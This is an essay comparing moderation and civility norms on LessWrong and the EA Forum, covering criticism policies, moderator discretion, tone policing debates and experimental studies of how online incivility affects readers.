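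Yudkowsky wanted ordinary users to help by downvoting poor comments. Some hesitate because they fear being accused of groupthink or censorship, but he guessed that nine times out of ten the comment really is poor. His advice is about low quality in general, and a dull but polite commenter could ruin a forum as easily as a rude one.

The EA Forum's moderators care more about manners. *Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Lizka, 2025) is an excerpt from the team's internal handbook, which Addison describes as aspirational. The moderators think users should be able to expect that others won't call them names or twist their words. They regard it as their own problem if people feel threatened or worry about having to fend off trolls alone. They try to respond quickly and visibly, partly so that the targets of rudeness don't feel alone. A warning may therefore be worth giving even if the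 rude user never improves, because it may persuade other people to stay.

*Some moderation team principles* also warns against moderating too much. Users who fear being told off in public for arbitrary reasons will avoid useful behaviour, such as criticising other people's work. Moderators should check whether they are annoyed because someone has criticised something they like, and whether they could apply their decision as a general policy. They should be able to explain the decision, and it shouldn't surprise people who know the Forum well. Any moderator can issue a warning alone, but they must consult the rest of the team before banning someone.

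### Criticism on the EA Forum

The team applied these principles to criticism in a separate post. Good criticism is worth the time it takes to engage with. It may help its target improve or help everyone else, for example by showing that a project gets more money than it deserves. Bad criticism is "time-consuming to respond to and complicatedly wrong", and can damage a reputation without giving readers a more accurate picture.

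The moderators don't hide criticism just because they think it is bad. They expect that any measure strong enough to remove all the bad criticism would also remove some of the good, so they let users sort it out by voting and commenting. When they do take down a critical post or ban its author, it is usually for hostility, rudeness or straying off topic.

Suppose Mara publishes a post saying that Tom's company has halved its safety budget. She has misread the accounts. The company only moved some staff to another department, and Tom needs two days to explain this. Under the policy, her post stays up. But if she adds that everyone on the safety team is a coward and a liar, the moderators may act, whether or not she is right about the budget.

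The team encourages critics to contact the people they criticise before publishing and to give them time to reply, because readers often see an accusation and never return for the rebuttal. The moderators offer to contact the organisation on a critic's behalf. They call these steps "practices" to make clear that they won't penalise anyone for skipping them.

Several commenters still worried that the extra work of advance contact would reduce criticism, and that critics would look lazy if they admitted that it would have put them off. People may also argue about whether the critic gave enough notice instead of discussing the criticism. One commenter feared that the expectation would in practice favour influential organisations over less influential people. Another thought it better to clear up misunderstandings in public, since other readers may share them. That seems right for a disagreement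 about a published report. Advance contact makes more sense for an accusation of deliberate misconduct, where a mistake could do lasting harm, unless the critic has reason to fear retaliation.

The EA Forum's written rules separate manners from quality quite clearly, but the two are harder to separate in practice. In 2026, for example, the moderators put a rate limit on a user partly because of misunderstandings that they considered hard to dispel.

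### Written rules or a moderator's judgement

LessWrong's moderators have never drawn that line so sharply, and in 2023 they had to explain why they didn't want a written code. Ruby's reluctance in *Should LW have an official list of norms?* came partly from doubting that the staff's judgement was better than that of active users, who already vote according to their own sense of what makes a comment good. Ruby thought their combined votes captured more than any list could.

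Ruby also quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky cites the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who taught that every parry should also be a move to cut the enemy. Yudkowsky argues that every step of reasoning should likewise bring you closer to the correct answer, and that following the proper form doesn't excuse failing to reach it.

In reply, one user, who had already written two posts against proposed norms, called talk of norms "toxic" and wanted to get back to probability theory and AI. Another thought that explicit lists of norms help users very little but help moderators stay consistent with one another. A third suspected that a list would turn the preferences of popular, high-status users into official virtues.

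A couple of weeks later, in *Thoughts on LessWrong norms, the Art of Discourse, and moderator mandate*, Ruby gave the moderators' judgement a more central place. The "Art of Discourse" is Ruby's name for the ways of communicating that lead people to true beliefs. A community can't make a norm work just by choosing it. Moderators try to follow this art by applying their own understanding of good discussion. They also give weight to people they respect, such as Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and to the preferences of the site's core contributors.

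In comments reprinted in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong moderator, gave a practical reason for not relying on written rules. The site's default rules suit people who mean well and occasionally have a bad day. But Arnold thought that Achmiz and Sabien, who were then in conflict, each had a strong idea of what LessWrong should be and pushed for it as hard as the rules allowed, while still obeying specific instructions. It is difficult to write rules that work for people who do this.

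The main objection is that users can't check a ruling against an unwritten ideal. If a moderator warns Tom for breaking a rule against insults, Tom can point out that he insulted no one. But if the warning is for falling short of the Art of Discourse, he can only argue that the moderator has misunderstood the art, and the moderator will judge that argument too. One commenter said that law, for all its flaws, gives people a standard for recognising errors. Ruby replied that the art is such a standard, because it exists independently of the moderators and users can tell them they are wrong about it. Another critic answered that an official's sincere devotion to an abstract ideal doesn't limit their power. Written rules let people with different aims know in advance what they are free to do.

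A defender of the moderators thought that a forum should try to get some of the benefits of law but needn't meet the standard of justice expected of a country. On this view, it could act more like a company, which may dismiss an employee who has broken no particular rule. This is a reasonable defence of the moderators' discretion, but most of the objection still applies, because an employee dismissed this way can't easily check the decision either.

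Habryka has since tried to make up for this by taking personal responsibility. He considered appointing a panel of impartial judges but expected its members to put in too little effort, because they would have less at stake than he does. He also thinks committees tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Instead, he promises to wait at least a few days before banning an established user, to encourage colleagues to publish their disagreements, and to make past decisions easier to find. People who remain unhappy can complain, leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him. These measures help users see who made a decision and why, and a record of past cases will make later ones somewhat easier to predict, but they don't give Tom a rule he can quote.

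LessWrong ended up with something between a written code and pure moderator discretion. Arnold had warned in the discussion under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that "the process here will not be democratic", though he and Habryka agreed that everyone should be able to comment on any rules the site made official. The draft *[Feedback please] New User’s Guide to LessWrong* referred to a separate list of norms, which Ruby had not yet written. The finished *New User’s Guide to LessWrong* has only links to Sabien's and Bensinger's lists instead. It does rank the penalties by severity, so newcomers can learn more exactly which penalties moderators may impose than which conduct might lead to them.

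### Sneering and bland approval

Habryka's 2025 post describes two ways in which a forum can go wrong. He calls them "attractors", because communities tend to slide towards them.

In the first, the *sneer attractor*, people tear others down without saying exactly what is wrong. Suppose someone responds to Mara's post with "Oh, another one of *these*." One reader may think the comment calls her alarmist, another ignorant, and a third attention-seeking. All three can approve of it without agreeing on anything, and Mara has no claim to answer. If she asks what the commenter meant, the commenter can say it was a joke. Habryka thinks this works because people who sneer together aren't trying to build anything together, so they never need to find out whether they agree. He doubts that LessWrong will become as bad as SneerClub, a forum known for mocking rationalists, but he fears that fewer people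 would offer new ideas, until only complaints remained.

The second is the *LinkedIn attractor*, in which people praise each other in vague terms and keep their disputes private. Members have a reason to protect each other's reputations, because the others will do the same for them. This harms outsiders who need to know whom to trust but are too scattered to take part in the bargain. In Habryka's example, a hospital wants to run a trial to find out which of its doctors are most effective, but the doctors jointly refuse because the results would damage the group's unity.

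A community can flatter its own members while sneering at everyone else, and pushing a forum away from one of these habits can push it towards the other. Habryka recognises that harsh critics help protect LessWrong from bland approval, and he says it is good that LessWrong is neither LinkedIn nor the EA Forum.

This account explains why moderators can't simply maximise politeness. Vague insults and vague compliments both give readers nothing to check. A rule against rudeness would deal with some sneers but not with empty praise, while asking people to say what they mean would help with both. "Your second paragraph confuses revenue with profit, which is an embarrassing mistake" is rude, but a ban on vagueness would allow it because Mara can check the claim.

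In his May 2026 reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis doubts that moderators can keep the benefits of harsh criticism without the discomfort. Habryka had reported that some users value LessWrong for forcing them to get their arguments together, while others find it unrewarding because commenters tear apart minor points. Davis thinks both groups are describing the same thing, since commenters can force an author to improve an argument only by pointing out what is wrong with it, and an error in a minor point can still mislead readers. He also notes that, in Habryka's account, the dissatisfied users don't complain that the criticisms are false.

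### Cheap questions and expensive answers

Habryka's other main idea is that criticism takes more effort to answer than to write. He guesses that an acceptable answer to a critical comment typically takes the author about five times as long as the comment took the critic. The critic can ask for a definition or an example without defending any position, and can stop replying at any time, while the author usually feels obliged to continue.

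On that estimate, someone who spends an hour writing twelve five-minute questions can create five hours of work for Tom. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone brings down a website by flooding it with requests. He doesn't think the ratio matters much among people who trust each other, but someone who dislikes an author can use it to burden them with work, however good the author's writing is.

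He contrasts this with a healthy mathematics department. A colleague who asks how you got from a lemma to the next step may be confused, or may have spotted a gap in your proof. Everyone can usually tell which from the tone of voice, and someone whose questions keep wasting time will lose standing and be asked to interrupt less. On a forum, readers come and go, threads can branch without limit, and text carries so little tone that a persistent questioner can always claim to be merely asking.

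Habryka concludes from this that veiled aggression calls for a heavier punishment than open aggression, using a standard argument from economics. If an offence gains someone *g* and moderators catch it with probability *p*, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than *g* ÷ *p*. Suppose *g* is 1. If moderators catch nine open insults in ten, a penalty slightly above 1.1 is enough. If they catch only one veiled insult in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10.

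The argument assumes that moderators punish only the guilty. But because veiled insults look like honest questions, they are hard to catch, and moderators are also more likely to punish someone who was honestly confused. The heaviest penalties would then go to the users whose guilt is least certain. Habryka partly guards against this by looking for a pattern. He accepts an occasional misreading, but holds users partly responsible if many readers consistently take their comments to mean something they deny. He also wants moderators to have the authority to "police the vibe" of comments without always explaining how the words create it. A user who disputes such a ruling has even less to argue against than one accused of breaching the Art of Discourse.

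Davis thinks it doesn't matter if asking a question takes less effort than answering it. Checking a claim is often easier than producing it, so good questions will usually take less effort than good answers. An honest author should welcome a question that exposes a real flaw, and readers can downvote the useless ones. He also denies that an author who leaves a question unanswered loses status to the critic. Thorough answers often earn authors many votes for the extra work, while probing questions rarely earn many.

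His reply works better for a single question than for a hundred, because Tom has to read each question before he can decide that it is useless, and votes don't save him that time. Voting may also be unreliable deep in a long argument. Habryka suspects that after about three levels of replies, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users, though he hasn't looked at the voting data and isn't confident.

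### Whether Tom can ignore the questions

Lizka tells EA Forum users in a guide that they needn't respond to every comment. If LessWrong authors felt equally free to ignore comments, the effort ratio would matter much less. Arnold similarly recommended handling tiresome threads by downvoting the comment, announcing that you won't engage, and moving on.

Habryka replies that ignoring a critic is often socially impossible, because readers may take silence as a sign that the author has no answer. Davis thinks they would be right to treat it as some evidence of that. The evidence is weaker when more of the authors who could answer don't reply. To use invented numbers, if 30% of authors can't answer a question and never reply, and 60% of those who could answer don't bother, silence raises the chance that an author has no answer from 30% to about 42%. If authors receive so many questions that 90%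 of those who could answer don't bother, silence raises it only to about 32%.

So silence should count little against an author who faces many questions. But a reader of one thread sees one unanswered question and may not know about the others. This supports Habryka's claim that telling authors to ignore critics won't fully solve the problem. It also suggests remedies short of a ban, such as limiting how many comments a user can leave under one post or showing readers how many questions the author has already answered. Davis points out that authors can already ban individual users from their own posts, so authors who dislike a commenter don't have to deprive everyone else of that person's criticism.

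### How much of this is about civility

The moderators act against much more than rudeness. One way to sort their reasons is to ask whether the problem would remain if the offender were perfectly polite.

| Complaint | Would courtesy solve it? |
|---|---|
| Insults, mockery and threats | Yes |
| Sneers that never state an objection | Partly; the writer also has to say what is wrong |
| Implying that an author who doesn't reply is ignorant | Partly; a polite hint can create the same pressure |
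| Many quick questions that take a long time to answer | No |
| Objections to minor points that miss the main one | No |
| Repeating an argument until the other side gives up | No |
| A newcomer's muddled first post | No |

Courtesy can make some of these problems worse. Habryka observes that patient people with hours to spare can win most internet arguments by attrition, as long as they don't insult anyone or show frustration. A moderator has an easy reason to step in if someone swears at Tom on the second day, but a person who thanks him for each reply and asks three more questions can continue for weeks.

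Arnold described how such behaviour escapes ordinary enforcement. If bad behaviour is rated from 0 to 10 and moderators act at 3, they never act against a user who repeatedly behaves at 2.5 or 2.9, though the total harm may be large. Anyone who objects to the latest comment seems to be overreacting, because readers don't see the previous fifty. Arnold said that one of the most common complaints he heard about LessWrong, from both newcomers and respected regulars, was that too many comments were nitpicking and seemed to miss the point. A rule against rudeness wouldn't address that complaint, which is about relevance and volume.

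The EA Forum and LessWrong respond differently to much the same problem. The EA Forum defines bad criticism as criticism that is wrong and takes a long time to answer, which closely resembles Habryka's asymmetric effort. Its stated policy is to tolerate such criticism if it is civil. Habryka writes that users who comment a lot but, in the moderators' view, seldom provide value probably do more harm than good, and that moderators will try to correct them. The EA Forum's policy is easier to apply fairly, because people are more likely to agree that a comment is insulting than that it is worthless. LessWrong's may protect authors better, but moderators have to judge the worth of criticism, sometimes including criticism of themselves.

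Both policies rest on the belief that unpleasant users drive good ones away, but the forums themselves provide little evidence for it. Habryka wrote that many top authors cited Achmiz as a top reason they didn't want to post or comment on LessWrong. Davis looked for these authors and found five users who had publicly said something negative about Achmiz's comments, but only Sabien clearly fitted Habryka's description. Scott Alexander, whom Habryka had named as an example, couldn't remember any experience with Achmiz. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz had turned into a good one. Davis is Achmiz's friend, and people can leave without saying why, so his count is probably too low. Still, it shows that moderators can overestimate how many people share a complaint.

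Whether a forum should remove a harsh critic depends on how the critic affects the authors who stay, not only on how many leave. Suppose a forum has 100 equally valuable authors and one critic drives away five. If the critic's comments make the remaining 95 authors' work just over 5% better, the gain roughly offsets the loss. If the comments don't improve that work, or make those authors too cautious to try anything new, the forum loses five authors and gains nothing in return. Removing a critic can also drive contributors away. After Habryka announced the ban, one user wrote that they were deactivating their account in protest, and supporters of the ban replied that they would miss that user's criticism.

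## The charge of tone policing

People who object to civility rules often call them *tone policing*, which means objecting to the manner of a complaint in a way that avoids or suppresses its content. The charge usually combines three claims:

- Softening a criticism removes part of its content.
- Demands for politeness weigh most on the people who have most to complain about.
- Arguments about manners take the place of arguments about substance.

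Any of these could be true without the others, and they need different replies.

The philosopher Alice MacLachlan describes the practice more exactly in *Tone-Policing and the Assertion of Authority* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. In her account, one person moves the conversation from what the other said to how they said it, then insists that it can't continue until the other changes their tone. A remark about tone is therefore not always tone policing. If Tom corrects Mara's figures and adds that it was unkind to call his colleagues cowards, he isn't tone policing, because he has set no condition for continuing the conversation. He would be tone policing if he refused to look at the figures until she apologised.

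MacLachlan adds that tone policers treat their own discomfort as reason enough to step in. By contrast, someone who advises a colleague against telling jokes in a funeral speech appeals to their shared understanding of the occasion. An EA Forum moderator who deletes a rude comment and offers to consider a revised version does delay the conversation until the tone improves, but relies on a published rule rather than personal discomfort. Habryka's wish for moderators to "police the vibe" without always explaining their rulings is closer to the tone policing she describes.

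### What gentler wording leaves out

In a LessWrong discussion, Ben Hoffman, who used to work for GiveWell, gave an example of a softened criticism. GiveWell recommends charities partly by estimating what it costs them to save a life. In his post *Drowning Children Are Rare*, Hoffman pointed out that GiveWell published very low estimates but had advised Good Ventures, a large foundation, not to fully fund GiveWell's top charities. He concluded that either rich foundations were letting people die whom they could cheaply save, or the true cost of saving a life was much higher.

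Zack Davis, who is not much of an advocate for politeness, had emailed him a gentler version of the passage, which he thought said approximately the same thing. The two versions differ in five places.

| Hoffman's wording | Gentler wording | What the change drops |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations are "hoarding money at the price of millions of preventable deaths" | They are "accumulating funds that could be used to prevent millions of deaths" | The claims that they hold the money for its own sake and that people are dying as a result |
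| The low cost estimates are "wildly exaggerated" | They are "significantly overestimated" | The size of the error, and a hint that somebody benefits from it |
| GiveWell "stands out as a problem" | GiveWell "is notable" | The direct statement that GiveWell is at fault, though the rest of the sentence still implies it |
| GiveWell worried that full funding would be "an unfair way to save lives" | It worried about "crowding out" other donors | The reason Hoffman attributed to GiveWell, which a different reason replaces |
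| The estimates are "severely distorted" | They are "systematically mistaken" | The severity, and the suggestion that something bent the figures |

Hoffman thought some of the changes were fine and adopted them. He was most disappointed by the loss of "hoarding". He had used the word to mean that GiveWell was not really weighing what the money could do elsewhere, whereas an organisation can accumulate funds for a good reason, such as saving up for a building. The change from "unfair" to "crowding out" also mattered. Crowding out is the worry that other donors will give less if one foundation pays for everything, a sensible concern for someone trying to save as many lives as possible. Unfairness is a much stranger reason to hold back. Hoffman said that GiveWell had given it as a reason, but Davis didn't know this, and the draft didn't make it clear.

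Hoffman called the other three changes basically innocuous, but the gentler sentence in one of them literally means that saving lives is even cheaper than GiveWell claimed, because an overestimated cost is higher than the true one.

The example supports the first claim because a sympathetic editor removed two points that mattered to the author, apparently without noticing. Readers also found the loss hard to spot. When Hoffman asked them which change had bothered him, one correctly picked "hoarding", but another picked the change from "problem" to "notable".

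However, the harsher wording didn't convey Hoffman's point very well either. The reader who guessed correctly took "hoarding" to mean that the foundations wanted to control the money. Hoffman meant a stereotyped habit of accumulation, which need not be a conscious scheme. He could have written, "These foundations seem to pile up money out of habit, without asking how many lives it could save today." That names the fault bluntly without insulting anyone. To make the point about unfairness clearer, he later added a quotation and a link, which are more informative than a stronger adjective would be. An estimate of how far off the figures were would similarly be more useful than "wildly".

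This remedy works less well when the criticism is an accusation. Hoffman feared losing the ability to say that "the process generating opinion X is untrustworthy" and be heard, because people treat such statements as attacks. However carefully he words it, he is still telling people that they may be misleading the public. A norm against upsetting anyone would therefore suppress the claim itself. The charge of tone policing counts against civility if that includes sparing people's feelings, but not against a rule that forbids only insults, mockery and needless rudeness. Such a rule would still let critics question someone's honesty in the way Sabien recommended.

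The reader who guessed correctly had been arguing for more considerate discussion, but opposed any rule against Hoffman's original wording and would have thought worse of GiveWell for complaining about it. Hoffman was only partly reassured. He expected that constant social pressure would gradually make him less clear, make him pick fights to compensate, or make him stop paying attention to the site.

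Other participants disagreed about what clear criticism requires. One wanted to combine the norms of a philosophy club with those of a court, which doesn't assume good faith, but without a court's heavy punishments. Another replied that courtroom words can make criticism less clear. A critic who writes "fraud" may mean a shared habit of distorting the facts, but most readers will take it as an accusation of a crime. This participant judged clarity by what readers understand, not by what the writer says. By that standard, "fraud" can be unclear because it suggests more than the critic means, and "is notable" can be unclear because it suggests less.

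### Who has to stay calm

The claim that politeness burdens some people more than others comes mostly from writers on race, gender and political protest. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what slavery and its aftermath had done to black Americans. Buckley agreed that the situation was "dastardly" but argued that anger about it would only make things worse for black Americans.

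Srinivasan is willing to assume that anger generally makes things worse, but she objects that this doesn't settle whether people should be angry. If an unfaithful lover says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more", the prediction may be correct, but it doesn't address the complaint and gives the other person something else to be angry about.

She calls anger *apt* when it responds to a real moral wrong and the angry person knows about the wrong, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. She compares apt anger to appreciating beauty. Someone who knew about every injustice and always acted correctly, but felt nothing, would be missing something of value. Anger is also a way of calling on other people to recognise the wrong.

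If showing anger will harm their cause, victims of injustice have to choose between expressing fitting anger and improving their situation. Srinivasan calls this *affective injustice*, a further burden on people already wronged. She thinks appeals to rationality or civility often protect the status quo, since the people with the most reason to be angry are also the ones who most threaten it.

Srinivasan rejects an obvious reply, that people may feel as angry as they like provided they don't act angrily. For many people, she argues, shouting or grimacing is part of being angry. Allowing them the feeling without the behaviour is like letting someone take a pound of flesh but no blood. She extends this point to speakers like Baldwin, whose anger turns quickly into words.

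Her answer is less convincing for a forum, where people can reread a comment before posting it. Baldwin's speech also suggests that people can express anger without insults. He began quietly, and the force of the passages Srinivasan quotes comes from what he says was done to him and his people. Srinivasan also doubts that apt anger at injustice conflicts with whatever duties of civility people have. Her argument is therefore a strong objection to requiring a calm tone but a weak objection to banning name-calling.

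Other critics reject the defence of anger. In *Aptness Isn't Enough*, Paytas (2022) argues that people should give up anger even when it is a response to a real wrong. One EA Forum commenter complained that nearly all of Srinivasan's examples involve causes that she and her readers support, and argued that a fair assessment must allow for the high chance that an angry person's cause is unjust.

That chance is a particular problem for moderators. If they allowed insults only from people whose anger was apt, they would have to decide whether Mara's accusation was true before ruling on her language. Banning all insults lets them leave that question to the people arguing.

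The political scientist Alex Zamalin, who wrote *Against Civility*, argues that civility has been used to silence justified dissent. In the CUNY Graduate Center interview *Instead of Calls for Civility, We Need Civic Radicalism* (2021), he gives the example of the many moderates in the 1960s who urged Martin Luther King to be patient, obey a curfew and refrain from protesting.

Messina (2022), in *Ethics in Conversation*, replies that Zamalin uses "civility" for very different things, including politeness, nonviolence, compromise and obedience to the law. Someone can defend one without defending the rest. For example, the moderates in Zamalin's discussion of King objected to what he was doing and when, so perfect manners wouldn't have satisfied them. The nearest equivalent on the EA Forum is the optional request that critics contact an organisation before publishing, which can delay even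 a polite complaint.

Messina takes a more general worry from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that objections to sarcasm and invective would deserve more sympathy if people ever proposed to forbid them to both sides. He thought people wanted to restrain only their use against the prevailing opinion. The natural reply is to apply the rule to everybody. The EA Forum's ban on needless rudeness covers Tom's reply as much as Mara's post, though that doesn't show whether moderators apply such rules evenly.

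A civility rule can burden one side more even when it is applied evenly. An organisation defending its record can usually do so in mild language, while someone accusing it of wrongdoing may find mild language inadequate. MacLachlan argues that a standard of detachment favours whoever the subject harms least, and encourages listeners to think that being unaffected makes a person more credible. When someone keeps repeating an angry complaint, listeners may also treat each repetition as further proof that the speaker is unreasonable. Bailey (2018) argues that silencing people in this way produces more anger. The process can therefore reinforce itself, much like the quarrels Sabien described. Civility norms cause this harm even when nobody misuses them, but a forum can reduce it by banning insults without requiring people to be calm.

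The political theorist Teresa Bejan defends *mere civility*, a low standard that people meet grudgingly so that they can keep disagreeing, and it answers many of these objections. Her model is Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who thought a tolerant society could include people who openly despised each other's beliefs. Her view implies that tone policing is itself a failure of civility. In a published conversation (Boulding and Bejan 2022), she said that one of the main demands of civility is to tolerate *other people's* incivility and stop accusing them of it, because no one judges it impartially.

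Messina's main objection to mere civility is that it does not rule out caricaturing opponents or dismissing them with a sneer, so it does little to make disagreement productive. He wants people to answer the arguments others actually give and to presume good faith unless they have strong evidence against it. But he wants them to apply this standard to their own conduct, not to police everyone else's.

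Bejan accepts that some settings, such as a seminar, need more than mere civility. LessWrong and the EA Forum resemble seminars in that nobody has to join them and a banned user can write elsewhere, so they can reasonably ask more of people than a state can. But so much of the argument about AI risk takes place on them that a ban hurts a critic more than losing a place in a seminar would. That is a reason to enforce few rules and leave the higher standards as advice, which is roughly what the EA Forum's written guide does.

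### When form replaces substance

In 2022 effective altruists offered at least $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. According to *Announcing a contest*, the money came from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped organise the contest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2022) entered *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which attacked the contest itself.

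The organisers wanted to reward work that changed their minds about something important, but they also listed virtues the judges would look for. Mowshowitz thought the judges should ask only whether an entry had changed their minds. He objected most to the request for "constructive and action-relevant" entries, which he called "a commonly used strategy to prevent criticism". Finding a flaw is a different job from fixing it, so employees who may report a problem only if they have a solution will leave some problems unreported.

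The organisers also invited people to steelman existing criticism for an effective altruist audience. Like Ozy Brennan, Mowshowitz expected steelmanners to remove whatever clashed with their own assumptions, which in this case meant the most important disagreements. He thought the contest welcomed criticism of the movement's tactics but discouraged challenges to its foundations. He listed 21 assumptions, beginning with utilitarianism, that he thought the contest took for granted. He added that the judges were all insiders.

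Mowshowitz's evidence was mostly a close reading of the announcement, which said it was "fine to just point out where something is going wrong". He conceded that a literal reading wouldn't support all his claims and relied on the "vibe" instead, which is hard for others to check. Some other evidence supports him. One reader had considered entering but was put off for the reasons he gave, and a commenter counted only four of the 31 prize-winning essays as criticism of effective altruism itself, leaving out Mowshowitz's own.

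But Mowshowitz's post, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, won a minor prize, and one judge wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that he was "really impressed" with its list of assumptions and had found only two errors. Mowshowitz said the prize proved his point "in a sense". He could have said the same if he had won nothing, so the prize can't be strong evidence for his view. In a later review on LessWrong, he called the post "largely a failed experiment" that hadn't changed minds, though he still thought its core idea was important. A reader disagreed, because the contest had done nothing to avert the disaster at FTX, which funded it, and had passed over an entry about conflicts of interest. That omission is embarrassing, but the judging criteria may not have caused it.

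Scott Alexander defends the right to ask for particular kinds of criticism. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, he imagines a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism, hoping to hear that he sings off-key or that the church picnic runs out of food. A woman tells him there is no God. Alexander thinks the pastor may say he wanted a different kind of criticism, as long as he said so beforehand and has thought seriously about God at some point.

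Alexander, in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, had also argued that narrow criticism is often more uncomfortable than broad criticism. He could name several people who would gain or lose status from a critique of one criminal-justice grant programme, but nobody who would be upset to hear that "we are all more interconnected than we think". So an organisation that asks for specific criticism isn't necessarily avoiding discomfort. Mowshowitz's complaint is still fair if the organisers asked for every kind of criticism and wanted only one.

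His argument is only a weak objection to civility, however. On his account, a polite essay against utilitarianism would have suited the contest no better than a rude one. He objects to the demand for approved forms, which organisers could drop while still refusing to publish insults.

People can also use the vocabulary of good reasoning to dismiss an argument. Bensinger made this complaint about "uncharitable", and "not truth-seeking" can work the same way. If Tom says that Mara isn't truth-seeking, she can't answer with evidence about safety budgets, because he has changed the subject to her character. This resembles the first step of tone policing, but with a focus on motives instead of tone. In one of the discussions about Hoffman's criticisms, for example, a participant told an opponent that their statements often looked too much like disguised attacks to be trusted, and admitted that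 this must be infuriating if it wasn't true.

Vague complaints can leave the objection unclear. One EA Forum user complained that "the content/framing seems not very useful", which could mean that the author was mistaken or merely unpleasant. Sabien and Davis both recommend quoting the passage being criticized, which would make the objection clearer.

Arguing about norms also takes time. Some EA Forum users warned, in reply to a proposal for more inclusive discussions, that once a group limits any topic, it will argue endlessly about the limits and people on both sides will feel less welcome. Enforcing standards of conduct can take a lot of time too, as Habryka found with Achmiz.

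But not policing manners doesn't guarantee more discussion of substance, because authors also leave. The participant who objected to courtroom language said that tense conversations in which they felt defensive were among their most stressful experiences and ruined their sleep. They said they would probably stop listening to criticism if they had to have such conversations all the time, but admitted that this was a selfish reason and that others should be suspicious of it. The users who warned about endless argument thought that people who leave tend to be less committed and therefore a smaller loss. However, they were discussing people who avoid uncomfortable topics, whereas Habryka worried that hostile comments would drive away some of LessWrong's top authors.

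People can also mention manners without making them the main subject. Under Mowshowitz's post on the EA Forum, one commenter wrote that it "feels intellectually lazy" to reject the movement's principles without saying why. Another commenter first guessed that Mowshowitz was thinking of markets, in which a selfish businessman can do a great deal of good, and only then suggested replacing the remark about laziness with "I know you're busy but I sure hope you'll find the time" to explain. The new wording drops the accusation about effort but keeps the request for reasons, and nobody demanded an apology before continuing the discussion. Mowshowitz confirmed that the guess was close.

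## What experiments show about incivility, reasoning and participation

Parts of the forum dispute are about how people behave, so experiments can help settle them. Sabien expects hostility to breed hostility, Davis thinks people can get things right whatever tone others take, and the moderators of both sites believe unpleasant users drive others away. Researchers have tested related claims, mostly on strangers reading news stories or arguing about politics.

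Together, the studies measure politeness, willingness to continue the discussion, persuasion and accuracy of belief. A reply can improve some of these and worsen others. Suppose Tom writes Mara a gracious reply that overstates his company's safety budget. She may thank him, stay in the discussion, accept his figure and end up worse informed than before. The forum dispute is mainly about accuracy, which few of the studies measure.

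### Insults under a news story

The best-known experiment studied people who read an argument without joining in. In *The “Nasty Effect”* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. Half the participants then read civil comments supposedly left by other readers, and half read rude ones. Two of the researchers, Brossard and Scheufele, wrote in a newspaper article, *The net effect of mischief makers* (2013), that both sets of comments made the same points at the same length, but the rude set included insults and swear words. The article reports 1,183 participants, while a UW-Madison press release, *Trolls win* (2013), reports 2,338.

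The rude comments widened the differences in opinion about the risk between religious and less religious readers, and between readers who already supported the technology and those who didn't. KPBS's *The 'Nasty Effect'* (2013) quotes Brossard's explanation that people who don't understand a complicated issue use rudeness as a mental shortcut.

According to UW-Madison, name-calling could raise or lower people's sense of the technology's risk, depending on their prior views. Popular accounts sometimes simplify this result. Brossard and Scheufele, for example, wrote that a personal attack was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater, which fits the published abstract less well.

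The experiment also doesn't show that readers became less accurate, because it measured their opinions without scoring them against a correct answer. Suppose two readers would rate a risk at 40 and 60 out of 100 after civil comments, but at 30 and 70 after rude ones. If the right answer is 50, rudeness makes both of them less accurate. If it is 80, one reader gets closer and the other gets further away, and their average error stays the same. But readers who let the word "idiot" affect their opinion are reasoning badly whatever the right answer is, because the word contains almost no information about silver particles. Many readers apparently don't judge an argument on its merits, though Davis may be right that they should.

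This result may not be robust. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), a University of Zurich study, repeated the experiment with 162 people and added nuclear power as a second technology. It found the effect only for nuclear power, and only in combination with readers' prior attitudes. This fits poorly with Brossard's explanation, since people are probably more familiar with nuclear power than with nanotechnology.

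The Zurich study was too small to settle the matter. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 40 saw each combination of topic and tone. Comparing two groups of 40 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Effects in this field are often much smaller. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van’t Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) combined 35 studies and estimated that incivility lowers political trust by 0.19 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen an uncivil exchange would report less trust than one who had seen a civil exchange about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if incivility made no difference. A study would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

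### What rudeness costs the rude side

In an experiment with 170 people, Graf, Erba and Harn also found that readers thought less of uncivil commenters and trusted the information in their comments less (*The Role of Civility and Anonymity on Perceptions of Online Comments*). Anonymity made no difference. Some loss of trust may be reasonable if rude people tend to be careless with facts. But if Mara's figures are right and readers discount them because she called the safety team cowards, the readers end up less well informed.

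*The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication* (Lu and Tu, 2024) reports a similar experiment from September 2020, when Americans were arguing about masks. Lu and Tu showed 522 people a social media post promoting masks, with civil or uncivil comments for or against them. Incivility weakened people's intention to wear a mask and reduced the benefit of supportive comments. People who opposed masks became more willing to wear one when they saw no civil comments supporting their opinion. Incivility therefore seems to have hurt whichever side used it. The study measured intentions, though, and people can intend to wear a mask without having accurate beliefs about what masks do.

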